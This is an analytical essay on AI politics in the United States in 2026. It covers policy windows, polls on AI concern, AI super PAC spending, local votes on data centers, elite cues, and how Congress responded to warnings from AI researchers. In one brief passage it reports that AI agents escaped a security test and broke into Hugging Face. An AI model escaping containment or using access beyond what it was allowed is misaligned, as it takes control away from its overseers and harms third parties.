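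Policy windows are usually short because people lose interest, the official who cared about the subject leaves, or the government does something minor and everyone feels they have dealt with the problem. There is rarely time to invent a proposal after a window opens, so specialists need to have worked out beforehand whether it is practical, what it costs and who will object. Kingdon used the term "policy entrepreneurs" for people who connect a proposal to a problem, and found that they often spent years getting colleagues used to an idea before anyone could act on it.

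After Sandy Hook, everyone recognized the problem and senators had a proposal ready, but political support fell a few votes short. Another chance to pass a gun law came in May 2022, when a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, ten days after a mass shooting in Buffalo. The Senate passed a law within about a month, by 65 votes to 33, but there was only enough support for a smaller proposal than the one that failed in 2013. The law added checks for buyers under 21 but still did not require checks on all private sales.

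Kingdon's account can explain almost any outcome afterward, because a law's passage can be credited to an open window and its failure to something missing. But it can't be used to predict when a window will open or how alarming an event must be to open one. Its advice to have a bill ready is still sound, because drafting one early takes little effort compared with what is lost by missing the few weeks in which it could pass.

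The kind of event also affects which proposal benefits. If criminals used AI to shut down a power grid, legislators would probably consider cybersecurity rules first. Advocates of a limit on superintelligence would have to explain why the attack also justified their bill, and they would be competing with every other group that had a bill ready.

### A popular proposal with well-funded opponents

Polls generally show broad support for regulating AI, but few people name AI as the country's most important problem, and companies can spend heavily against rules they dislike. Based on past research, most proposals in this position would not pass. Proposals with majority support in every income group passed 40% of the time within four years. Gilens and Page estimated a 16% chance for proposals that five powerful groups strongly opposed and none supported, when citizens were evenly divided. The chance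 for a popular AI bill with strong industry opposition is probably somewhere between these figures. Both figures come from issues prominent enough for pollsters to ask about before 2003, so they may be too high for a bill that few people have heard of.

The theory of quiet politics predicts that if a bill passes, the companies it covers will have influenced the details. A shocking event could quickly improve the odds of passage, but mainly for proposals that already exist and address the event itself.

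Because policy is hard to change, advocates also have an advantage when they defend existing law, as they did when the Senate rejected the moratorium on state AI laws. They have a harder task when they propose a federal safety law.

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) similarly predict that while AI has low salience, elites and the technology lobby will decide policy, and the result will favor faster development unless a large part of the public mobilizes. Several of them work for organizations that run or study campaigns to mobilize the public, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but it also follows from Culpepper's and Burstein's work. To raise salience, Trippenbach and colleagues recommend talking about jobs and children, which people already care about, instead of extinction.

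Concern about jobs and children could create an issue public much faster than arguments about superintelligence would. But those voters will reward politicians for laws on jobs and children. A legislator could satisfy them with age limits for chatbots and money for retraining workers, without requiring any company to test whether people can still control its most capable model.

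## Public concern about AI and the 2026 American vote

Americans elected a new Congress on November 3, 2026. Pollsters asked about AI throughout that autumn, so readers can compare how many people were worried about it with how many let it affect their vote.

### What Americans told pollsters

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, asked adults nationwide how concerned they were that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Thirty-eight percent were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned, for a headline figure of 73%. People can say they are "somewhat concerned" without being very worried, so 38% is probably the better estimate of how many took the danger seriously. Public warnings about AI agents that month may have raised both numbers.

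In the same poll, 86% supported making AI developers meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development," and 9% opposed it. The question includes a drawback, which many poll questions don't, but it leaves out who would write the standards and what would happen to a company that failed to meet them.

Far fewer people wanted AI companies to stop. Given four options, 30% chose stopping work on powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, while 47% chose slowing down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on September 18, also found that Americans wanted slower development but not a halt. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports similar views among 2,140 adults whom the research center AP-NORC surveyed between September 24 and 28 (margin of error 2.9 percentage points). Sixty-four percent thought AI was developing too quickly,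 8% too slowly, and about a quarter at the right pace. Most Democrats (76%) and a smaller majority of Republicans (54%) said too quickly.

These results seem to conflict with a survey of more than 10,000 people in five countries by the Seismic Foundation, which studies public opinion on AI. The foundation reported that concern about losing control of AI had fallen from 67% to 36% in two years. The figure could fall that much without anyone becoming less worried if the earlier survey asked about loss of control alone and the later one asked people to weigh it against other dangers. Quinnipiac's results show how large this effect can be. Although 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival, only 33% picked autonomous AI agents when asked whether those or people misusing AI concerned them more.

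Some of the fall may be real, because many people got used to chatbots over those two years and no catastrophe happened. But Seismic's figures combine five countries and predate the September warnings, so they are a poor guide to what Americans thought just before the election.

### Why salience ranged from 0.5% to 56%

In October the *New York Times* and Siena asked voters which issue mattered most in deciding their vote and let them give any answer. Fewer than 0.5% said AI or data centers. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) note in *Was this the AI election?* that this put the subject in joint 19th place, far behind the economy at 22%. Yet in NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centers were crucial or a major factor in their choice of a candidate for Congress.

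Most other results fall between these two. Those below come from Hashim and colleagues, Lundry's *Data Center Doldrums* (2026), Mills's *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (2026), and Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026).

| Poll | What people had to do | Share for AI or data centers |
|---|---|---|
| *New York Times*/Siena, October | Name the issue that mattered most, without a list | under 0.5% |
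| Cygnal, after the election | Say what drove their vote | 1% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, October | Pick the country's most important problem | 3% |
| NBC News, October | Pick the country's most important issue | 3% |
| TrueDot, October | Pick the most important issue in their vote | 3% |
| AP Voter Poll, November | Say whether AI data centers were "crucial" | about 25% |
| NBC exit poll, November | Say whether AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor | 56% |

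To name AI in answer to an open question, people have to think of it without help and rank it above rent, health care and everything else. In NBC's exit poll, the interviewer had already mentioned AI, and voters could call as many issues important as they liked. AI came last of the five issues, with 56% calling it a crucial or major factor, compared with 90% for government corruption, 89% for the cost of living, 74% for the war in Iran and 73% for immigration enforcement. These shares add up to 382%, so the average voter gave that rating to nearly four of the five issues.

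TrueDot, a polling firm, measured how much wording alone can change poll results. On October 29 it surveyed 1,952 registered voters and split them at random. It asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, and 57% answered "a lot" or "some." It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and only those who said yes were asked how much. In that half, 33% reported any influence. The 24-point gap is hard to attribute to OpenAI, which paid for the survey and might have preferred a low number, because both halves took the same survey in the same week.

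A politician needs to know how many people would change their vote over AI, and none of these polls measured that directly. The single-choice figures are probably closer to the answer than the exit poll, because people who put an issue first are more likely to switch parties over it. But they can still mislead, because a ranking of issues doesn't show how organized people are or how much politicians fear them. In a *New York Times*/Siena poll of battleground states, for example, AI ranked above gun policy, although gun owners had helped defeat the 2013 background-check bill.

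Brad Carson, who leads Public First, a network of political committees that favors AI safety rules, says that politics is about "stitching together intense voters." In a House race with 300,000 voters, 0.5% is 1,500 people. If all 1,500 switched from one candidate to the other, the margin would change by 3,000 votes, or one percentage point. This could decide a close race, but many of them would have voted for that candidate anyway.

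AI may not remain a low priority for voters. In March 2026, it ranked 30th of 40 issues in Blue Rose Research's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026), but its importance was rising faster than that of any other issue the firm tracked. Six months later, it still ranked last of 13 issues in a poll of 1,502 registered voters described in *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026), although half of those voters thought AI was moving too fast. The poll's sponsor, an organization founded by Alex Bores, a New York legislator who campaigns for AI regulation, would have hoped for a higher ranking.

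### Which messages move people

If support is already high and salience is low, a campaign might gain more by moving people to act than by winning their agreement. Trippenbach and colleagues tested several themes on 1,063 respondents. Risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize people, and extinction had the least, in every demographic group. The researchers suggest that extinction mobilizes people less because they avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and can't easily connect extinction with their own lives.

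The research group Social Change Lab got a similar result for extinction in March 2026. It randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI, then measured how willing they were to act. On a 100-point index, environmental harm scored 100, job loss 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14. More than a quarter of participants then signed a real petition for AI regulation, so the study measured some behavior as well as stated willingness. But signing a petition is easy, and the result may not apply to Americans.

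Jobs came near the top in one test and well below the environment in the other. Both tests indicate that a campaign trying to get as many people as possible to act should not open with extinction. Some people who worry about AI's present harms say they would refuse to join a movement focused on extinction, because they think its arguments are wrong and help AI companies advertise how powerful their products are.

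There is still a good case for talking plainly about extinction. A message can come last in a test and still be useful, and 38% of Americans were already very concerned about human survival. A full argument can also do more than a short message. Most of the newcomers at Nate Soares's Harvard talk raised their estimate of the risk, although this was a small audience that had chosen to come. In experiments with 10,800 British and American participants, the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi found that reading about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about immediate harms.

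Officials also can't write a rule against loss of control if nobody has told them it is the danger. ControlAI used the word "extinction" with British lawmakers and still won well over 100 supporters. A group that mainly fears extinction but talks only about electricity bills is easy for opponents to attack if they find out.

Jobs and children are probably the better subjects for a mass campaign with a limited goal, but the people who will draft or vote on a safety law need to hear about extinction. Campaigns can't keep these audiences entirely separate, since lawmakers see the advertisements too. In one Montana advertisement, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano warned ordinary voters that AI might cause extinction. Nobody has published evidence of whether it changed any votes.

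### How much the AI networks spent

Two networks of super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates, fought over AI. Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025 with about $100 million, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna Brockman, also made large donations. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the other network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million, and the company gave millions to an associated nonprofit on the condition that none of it went to elections.

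Reports of "AI" spending on the election range from about $10 million to $250 million because they count different things. The figures below come from White's *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026), Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), and Stan.

| Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $250 million | Cryptocurrency and AI super PACs together |
| about $170 million | Cryptocurrency super PACs |
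| $79 million | AI super PACs on both sides, in 68 House and Senate races |
| $50.7 million | Leading the Future and Public First, primaries only |
| about $10 million | Leading the Future, general election only |

The cryptocurrency and AI totals add up to about $249 million, which is consistent with the largest figure, $250 million. But quoting $250 million as AI spending overstates it about threefold. The AI total is $79 million, and part of that came from the side that wants more regulation.

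The $79 million that AI super PACs on both sides reported spending on congressional races doesn't cover everything either. Leading the Future raised more than $100 million and ended the campaign with just over $20 million, so this one network used about $80 million. Some of that may have gone to staff, state politics and general advertising. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarizes an analysis by The Intercept, which found that the network had sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies. A watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

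### What the money achieved

The largest fight was the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. The total was roughly $23 million by Stan's figures, or $21.3 million by Sledge's. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher.

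The industry spent money to defeat Bores and he lost, but the winner, Lasher, did not oppose regulation and had also campaigned on AI safety. Bores lost even though Public First, which supported him, had spent almost twice as much as Leading the Future. An ally at the advocacy group Encode AI told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026). Bores later said the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI." Both had an interest in saying so, but Bores did finish second, which candidates polling in single digits don't usually do.

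Leading the Future may have cared less about winning this seat than about influencing the next legislator who considers writing an AI bill. That legislator could notice that Bores lost, or that the attacks made him nationally known and attracted about $15 million in support. One race can't show which lesson politicians learned.

The networks were more cautious after June. In late October Sledge calculated that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent most of its general election money on candidates who were expected to win. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, for the Republican Darline Graham, a senator from South Carolina. She lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline."

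The day after the election, White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, counted 12 competitive races with a known result. Cryptocurrency and AI super PACs had backed the losing side in nine of them, and had spent $74.7 million on losing sides and $28.3 million on winning ones. Much of this was cryptocurrency money, especially in Ohio's Senate race, so the results are better evidence that super PACs can lose than of how voters felt about AI.

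Overall win rates are even less informative. Fairshake, the main cryptocurrency network and a model for the AI networks, backed the winner in about 92% of its races. White found that it had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite, but only ten of the 18 competitive ones.

According to Gadget Review's *AI Is Buying the 2026 Midterms*, AI-funded groups mostly ran advertisements about immigration, public safety and the cost of living rather than AI. If so, voters who rejected a candidate backed by the AI industry may not have known the industry was involved.

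### The votes on data centers

Some Americans voted directly on data centers through local ballot measures. The election website Ballotpedia counted 41 of these measures, and the industry lost 40. According to Mills, voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centers and rejected 13 that would have helped developers build them. The industry's one win was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for large developments.

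Lundry counted 47 measures, six more than the other count, and all but the same one went against data centers. Both counts have 21 measures in Ohio, so the difference comes from other states. Lundry's tracker, Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), includes rules that towns wrote to stop a data center, and nine of its measures never use the words "data center." This probably explains at least some of the difference. Reason wrote the day after the vote that the industry had won two measures, but the later counts agree that it won one.

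The results were lopsided almost everywhere, but the margin depended on what the ballot asked.

| Type of measure | Number | Average vote for restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions on tax breaks | 1 | 87% |
| Advisory question on allowing data centers | 10 | 81% |
| Vote on a specific project | 6 | 79% |
| Ban on data centers of any size | 4 | 78% |
| Temporary pause | 7 | 74% |
| Ban above a certain size or power use | 14 | 71% |
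| Procedural rule that doesn't mention data centers | 5 | 51% |

A safety law for AI developers would look more like the last row than the others. It would require plans, reports and inspections, which voters can't picture as easily as a building at the edge of town. But five small local measures are too few to predict how a statewide vote on AI safety would go.

These voters also weren't a representative sample of the country. About 260,000 people voted on the 47 measures, fewer than in the hypothetical House race above, and many lived near a proposed project. But opposition extended beyond those towns. About three-quarters of voters in both the NBC and CBS exit polls opposed a data center in their community, and *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) cites an October poll in which 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data centers.

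### Whether AI moved votes for Congress

Democrats won control of Congress, and several of their most prominent winners had campaigned against data centers. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) lists Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia after long Republican control. Aronoff (2026) also sees the issue's influence in a surprise Democratic win in southern New Jersey, in *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?* In Ohio's Senate race, Sherrod Brown ran advertisements calling the Republican Jon Husted "the face of data centers in Ohio," and won by about five points.

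These candidates might have won anyway, because voters were angry about prices and corruption, and Republicans did badly almost everywhere. As a rough test, if voters had been punishing candidates friendly to the AI industry, Republicans backed by Public First should have done better than those backed by Leading the Future. In *Fortune*'s tally of the closest races, which Stan cites, most Republicans backed by either network lost. This suggests a bad year for Republicans more than a reaction to AI, although few voters probably knew who had paid for the advertisements.

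Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost had records it rates as favorable to AI. But many Republicans who kept their seats may have similar records. Evidence that AI hurt the losers would require comparing them with other Republicans in equally close districts, which Newsweek doesn't do.

Data centers alone are unlikely to have produced Brown's five-point margin over Husted in Ohio. To turn a tie into a five-point win, 2.5% of voters must switch from one candidate to the other. In TrueDot's national survey, 3% of voters ranked data centers first. If the share was similar in Ohio, five out of six of those voters would have had to switch from Husted to Brown because of data centers. Voters who ranked the subject lower could also have switched.

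Advertising data also count against a large effect. According to *Reason*, Democrats who featured data centers in their advertisements tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. *Reason* suggests that Democrats gained little by raising the subject because Republicans had turned against data centers too. Alternatively, candidates in difficult races may have been more willing to try a new subject. Either explanation would allow for a small effect.

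Many people who opposed data centers voted for the party more favorable to building them. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that 62% of Republicans opposed having a data center in their community, but Republicans still mostly voted for Republican candidates. However, NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026) reports that voters in battleground areas preferred Democrats on AI data centers by 21 points. The group Climate Power commissioned that poll, and preferring a party on one issue doesn't show that the issue changed anyone's vote.

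AI probably changed some votes, mostly by adding to anger about bills and powerful companies, but it is unlikely to have decided many races. Its effect on politicians is easier to see, because candidates responded before they had proof that the subject would lose them votes. Democratic campaign officials mentioned AI or data centers in their published guidance for almost half of the key battleground races, and a super PAC backed by President Trump attacked Democrats over their links to data centers. A Democratic adviser noticed that Governors Greg Abbott of Texas, a Republican, and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, a Democrat, both became more skeptical of new data centers as the election approached.

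### Whether data center opponents support action on AI risk

Most opponents of data centers seem to care a lot about location, whereas someone who opposed them out of fear of AI would object to them anywhere. In a Stockton University poll that Lundry cites, 65% of New Jersey voters opposed data centers in their own town, 52% in the state and 40% in the country as a whole. At least a quarter of the voters polled objected to having one nearby but not to data centers in general.

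Their reasons also have little to do with AI. When TrueDot asked what worried voters about data centers, 23% chose higher electricity bills and 15% chose harms from AI, a category that could include lost jobs as well as extinction. Researchers at Harvard's Salata Institute found that electricity prices mattered less once their analysis included pollution, jobs and growth. A data center's expected effect on the community's quality of life was then nearly three times as important as any other factor they measured.

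The parties are further apart on data centers than on AI safety. Newsweek rates members of Congress on a scale from 1 (most skeptical of AI) to 5 (most favorable). On data centers the average Republican scored 3.64 and the average Democrat 1.97, but on safety the parties were close together. Among voters, Democrats had a large advantage on data centers in Climate Power's poll, but in September voters trusted Republicans slightly more on AI itself, according to *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026). AP-NORC found the parties about even, with 39% of adults trusting neither. Advocates who tie AI safety to the fight over data centers could divide the parties on safety, a subject on which they still mostly agree.

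Local opposition to data centers could reduce AI risk without anyone intending it. Advanced AI needs a great deal of computing power, and by one count this opposition stalled more than $156 billion of planned construction in 2025. If enough places refused data centers, companies would have to train their models more slowly. But if a town in Ohio bans anything above 25 megawatts, the project may only move to another county or country. And a company that pays for its own power plant and stops the noise can resolve most of the residents' complaints while training the same model.

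Data center opponents may be easier to recruit than other people, because they already go to meetings and distrust the companies. In TrueDot's survey, 28% said the feeling that politicians aren't listening had affected their vote, more than the 23% who cited the facilities themselves. That complaint overlaps with the worry that a few companies are deciding everyone's future. More than 800 community groups in 49 states have organized against data center projects. Advocates of safety testing could ask some of those groups to support a bill. The number that agreed would be better evidence than the ballot results of whether these opponents can be recruited.

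## How elites and the public influence each other

Several candidates turned against data centers in 2026 because they expected voters to care. Politicians also influence voters. Most people don't have time to study AI, so they form opinions about it partly from elite cues, which are signals from leaders and parties they trust.

### Opinions borrowed from leaders

The political scientist John Zaller argued in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) that people receive some of the messages leaders send, accept those that fit their loyalties, and answer pollsters from whatever is on their mind at the time. Someone with both hopes and fears about AI may sound worried the day after a news report about a rogue system and relaxed a week later, without having reconsidered anything.

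Paying attention to politics makes people more likely to hear a message but also better at resisting it. As the course handout *John Zaller's RAS Model* explains, people reject an argument that conflicts with their outlook only if they know enough to notice the conflict. The chance that a message changes someone's opinion is therefore

P(change) = P(receive) × P(accept, once received)

Suppose Democratic leaders start warning about AI. The figures below are invented, but they show what the model predicts for three Republican voters.

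| Attention to politics | Chance of hearing the warning | Chance of accepting it | Chance of changing opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 80% | 16% |
| Medium | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| High | 90% | 10% | 9% |

The moderately attentive voter is the easiest to persuade, because the inattentive voter rarely hears the warning and the attentive one recognizes it as the other party's message. If Republican leaders gave the same warning, the attentive voter would have no partisan reason to resist it. If this voter then had an 80% chance of accepting the warning, their overall chance of changing their mind would rise from 9% to 72%.

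When leaders of both parties agree, most people shift toward the leaders' view, and those who follow the news most closely shift furthest. If the leaders disagree, the views of Democrats and Republicans who follow the news closely grow further apart, while people who follow little news change their views little.

*What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* (Zaller, 2012) uses a 2008 survey of registered voters. Among the best-informed quarter, only 11% of those who wanted the US to stay in Iraq favored government action on global warming, compared with 63% of those who wanted it to pull out. The war has no bearing on how carbon dioxide affects the climate, so many of these people had probably learned both positions from the same party. Zaller allows that shared values could also produce this pattern.

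The 2012 essay also corrects the book. Later research found strong evidence that presidents and candidates can change what their supporters tell pollsters, but that supporters give these opinions little weight in elections. "They parrot the party line, but do not vote it," Zaller wrote. A president who declared AI dangerous could therefore raise support for that view in polls without creating many voters who would act on it. It is harder for leaders to create issue publics or change their views.

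Politicians also follow opinions that voters have yet to express. President Kennedy believed in 1963 that voters would remove him if South Vietnam fell to communism. Polls at the time didn't show that voters were so committed to South Vietnam, but Kennedy acted as if they were. When a party's leaders and voters change their views together, the leaders may have been guessing how the voters' views were about to change.

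### What moved American concern about climate change

Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins (2012), in *Shifting public opinion on climate change*, tried to measure how much elite cues matter compared with scientific news and the weather. They combined 74 surveys from January 2002 to December 2010, with 84,086 respondents, into a quarterly index. According to *Political leaders play key role in how worried Americans are* (2012), an Ohio State University summary, the index roughly matches the percentage of Americans who considered climate change a serious threat.

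The researchers measured elite cues by counting hearings, votes on climate bills and climate statements in congressional press releases. They compared these with extreme weather, scientific publications, media coverage and the work of advocacy groups, and allowed for the economy, oil prices and war deaths.

| Influence | Effect on public concern |
|---|---|
| Statements by Democrats in Congress favoring action | Raised it, one of the two strongest effects |
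| Republican votes against environmental bills | Lowered it, the other strongest effect |
| Economic conditions | Large, with less concern in bad times |
| Media coverage | Raised it, but coverage mostly followed politicians and the economy |
| Al Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth* | Raised it strongly but briefly |
| Major scientific reports and popular science articles | Raised it slightly |
| Routine scientific papers | None |
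| Droughts, floods, hurricanes and heat waves | None |

The index stayed between about 41 and 45 until 2005, then climbed to about 53 by the third quarter of 2007. During the climb, Republicans voted against environmental bills less often, and senators such as John McCain worked with Democrats on climate legislation. Brulle and Jenkins's *Partisan Battles and Shifting Public Opinion on Climate Change* describes how Republicans then began to question the threat. The index had fallen below 45 by the end of 2008. It rose again in spring 2009, while the House debated a climate bill, but soon fell back.

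Gallup surveys cited in The Journalist's Resource's *Shifting public opinion on climate change* show the same swing. The share of Americans who worried "a great deal" about global warming rose from 26% in 2004 to 41% in 2007, then fell to 28% in 2010. Climate scientists' views did not rise and fall with public concern over this period.

The study covers nine years, or 36 quarters, which is not much data for separating so many influences, and several of them moved together. Gore's film came out in 2006, when the economy was growing and the parties were cooperating. Concern began to fall before the financial crisis of autumn 2008, so the crisis can't have started the decline, but it probably deepened it. Democrats may also have spoken up because they sensed voters' growing worry, in which case the study overstates how much Democrats led opinion. The weather result applies to the country as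 a whole, but people whose own homes flooded may well have become more concerned.

Experiments with messages about expert agreement also found little change in support for action, which makes the weak effect of scientific news more credible. By the same logic, if one party began voting against safety bills, public concern about AI could fall even as the evidence of danger grew.

### The warnings of September 2026

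On September 8, 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he had quit Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, the last four months at Anthropic, and gave up his Anthropic equity when he left. He wrote on X that the people building AI believed "it could kill us all by the end of the decade."

Several current Anthropic employees publicly agreed. One of them, Samuel Marks, wrote that human extinction could happen within a few years. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reported that by September 11, dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, had called for urgent action.

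The heads of the companies joined in that weekend. eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay urging developers to increase their models' capabilities more slowly, and that Sam Altman and Elon Musk said within hours that they agreed. House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries said on September 13 that Congress needed to "act urgently" (ABC News' *House Democratic Leader Jeffries calls on lawmakers to 'act urgently' on AI* (2026)). The next day, Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer demanded a classified briefing for all senators.

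But Republicans controlled both chambers, and the House had four working days left before a six-week recess. Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN that if Congress rushed to regulate AI in an emergency session, "we will lose the race to China." He preferred members to meet the companies' executives, and the only related bill he scheduled was a narrow one about data centers. President Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president.

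Not every Republican agreed with Johnson and Trump. Representative Anna Paulina Luna of Florida asked for a special session on AI. Nathaniel Moran of Texas, who had co-sponsored an AI safety bill, wanted Congress to reduce the risks but take its time, because "we need AI to flourish." These Republicans disagreed more about urgency than about whether AI carried any risk.

*Action, not vacation* (Stan, 2026) reports that 107 House Democrats asked Johnson on September 17 to cancel the recess and hold votes on AI safeguards. He didn't hold those votes, and members went home to campaign.

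### What happened to the proposals

Members of Congress had suggested three main responses by the end of September.

| Proposal | What it would do | Status in early December |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Let the Department of Homeland Security order the slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful AI systems | In a House committee |
| Select committee on AI | Give a group of members the staff and time to investigate AI and recommend laws | Under discussion for the next Congress |
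| Superintelligence ban | Prohibit superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI | Not law |

The kill-switch bill was the only one of the three that existed before Coxon's warning. Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Moran introduced it on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed that AI agents built on its models had escaped a security test and broken into Hugging Face, a site where programmers share AI models and code. The bill would let officials intervene if a model took a risky action its developer hadn't intended (Rozen, 2026, *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers*).

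Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers a system only if it cost more than $100 million to train and an operator offering it to others earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident and could pay $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The bill excludes incidents during structured testing and systems that a company doesn't offer to outside users. The Hugging Face breach made the bill timely, but the bill might not have applied to it, because the breach began in a test and involved a model that OpenAI hadn't released.

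Lieu wants Congress to pass the bill before the new members arrive in January. House Democrats have since elected him to their fourth-highest post, but his bill has a rival. The FRONTIER Act, by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would stop states from imposing some new duties on AI developers. Lieu says he would reject a federal law that blocked stricter state laws. In November, Trahan published an outline that would let stricter state laws stand, but the new text of the bill had not yet appeared. People who agree that Congress should regulate AI can still fail to form a majority because they disagree about how far states may regulate it too.

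The select committee has attracted wider support, partly because it requires less of members. Senator Ruben Gallego proposed one in September, and Lieu had privately suggested one to House leaders. One senior House Democrat thought Coxon was wrong but liked the idea of a committee because it would save other members' staff from having to learn about AI. Some members worried that it would take work away from existing committees.

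After winning both chambers in November, Democrats made AI part of their leadership contest. Senator John Hickenlooper wrote to the two candidates for Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, asking for their AI plans. In the letter, he proposed a select committee and suggested that Congress consider banning recursive self-improvement (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). Van Hollen responded with a plan for mandatory independent evaluations of leading AI companies and a joint committee of both chambers (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, also favors a joint committee, with automated AI research as its main concern (*A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*).

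Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went furthest by backing a ban on superintelligence. Wu (2026), in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*, reported on September 23 that they and other progressives saw the ban as a priority for Congress and for Democrats who might run for president. Neither Hickenlooper's letter nor the main points of Van Hollen's plan include it.

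### Attention without a majority

One former employee and a few current ones got dozens of members of Congress to respond within three days. ControlAI had needed about a year of meetings to sign up its first 100 British lawmakers. The comparison overstates Coxon's success, because a member can call for action without agreeing to any particular bill, but it shows that a few people can get a legislature's attention.

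The number of votes needed stayed the same. The 107 Democrats who wanted to cancel the recess were 111 short of a House majority, and Johnson alone could keep their proposals off the floor. An election gave Jeffries control of the schedule, which doubling the number of worried researchers at Anthropic would not have done. Voters had mostly chosen their candidates for other reasons.

The new majority still won't be able to pass a safety law alone. Hickenlooper expected Democrats to hold at most 56 Senate seats. If all 56 supported a bill, they would need four Republicans to end debate and 11 to override a veto by Trump.

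Other steps need fewer people. The House can create its own select committee by a simple majority, without the Senate or the president. From January 3, 2027, Democrats will also be able to demand documents and testimony. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) keeps a running list of the investigations members have promised. The list includes AI companies, data centers, surveillance, Elon Musk and the chipmaker Nvidia, so AI risk will compete for time even with other technology subjects.

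The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had already signed a similar public warning about extinction in 2023, but it did not cause a comparable rush in Congress. Giving up his shares in one of the world's most valuable AI companies probably helped Coxon, because it made him harder to accuse of advertising the company's products than a chief executive who stays.

Earlier events had also made lawmakers more willing to listen. The Hugging Face breach had happened seven weeks before, and Anthropic had reported a similar scare. In early August the Trump administration had introduced a voluntary security review for advanced models. By July, 40 members of Congress had discussed AGI or loss of control, and advocates had briefed many congressional offices. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) had reported in June that House Democrats were working on AI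 policies in case they won the election, but disagreed about whether to compromise with Republicans or write sweeping rules.

The breach alone had led to a bipartisan bill and some questions from senators, a much smaller reaction than Coxon's warning received. The warning may have mattered more, but timing could also explain the difference. Congress was away for most of the weeks after the breach and returned six days after Coxon's post, seven weeks before an election. Some members may also have held these worries privately and needed to see colleagues speak first. Nobody can tell how much of the response Coxon would have received a year earlier, when fewer members knew the subject and no AI agent had broken into another company.

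### One hundred experts and 100,000 fans

In a 2019 interview with AI Impacts, Robin Hanson worried that people who heard too many early warnings about AI would stop believing them by the time the danger was real. He compared AI risk with space colonization, whose enthusiasts had been announcing for 50 years that the time had come and had always been wrong. When the time does come, he argued, people will assume they are hearing from the same enthusiasts and wait too long.

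Hanson thought this would be much easier to avoid with "only the 100 experts, and not the 100,000 fans." An expert can say that a pipe in a nuclear plant could break and that the owner should fix it. Among 100,000 fans, some will say the pipe is about to break, and when it doesn't, the public will blame the experts too. Once a cause is popular, nobody can control what its supporters say. Hanson accepted that the fans had helped bring money, attention and effort to AI risk.

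Careful wording only partly solves the problem. Suppose experts say that the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 is 10%, and they are exactly right. Nine times out of ten, there will be no catastrophe and they will look foolish. A listener who was undecided between their 10% and a skeptic's 0.1% shouldn't change much after a quiet few years. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the experts' figure was correct falls from 50% to

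0.9 / (0.9 + 0.999) ≈ 47%

Few people will do this calculation, but many will remember that somebody predicted the end of the world and it didn't happen. Although Coxon said only that AI "could" kill everyone by the end of the decade, people will remember the date more easily than the "could" if the decade ends safely.

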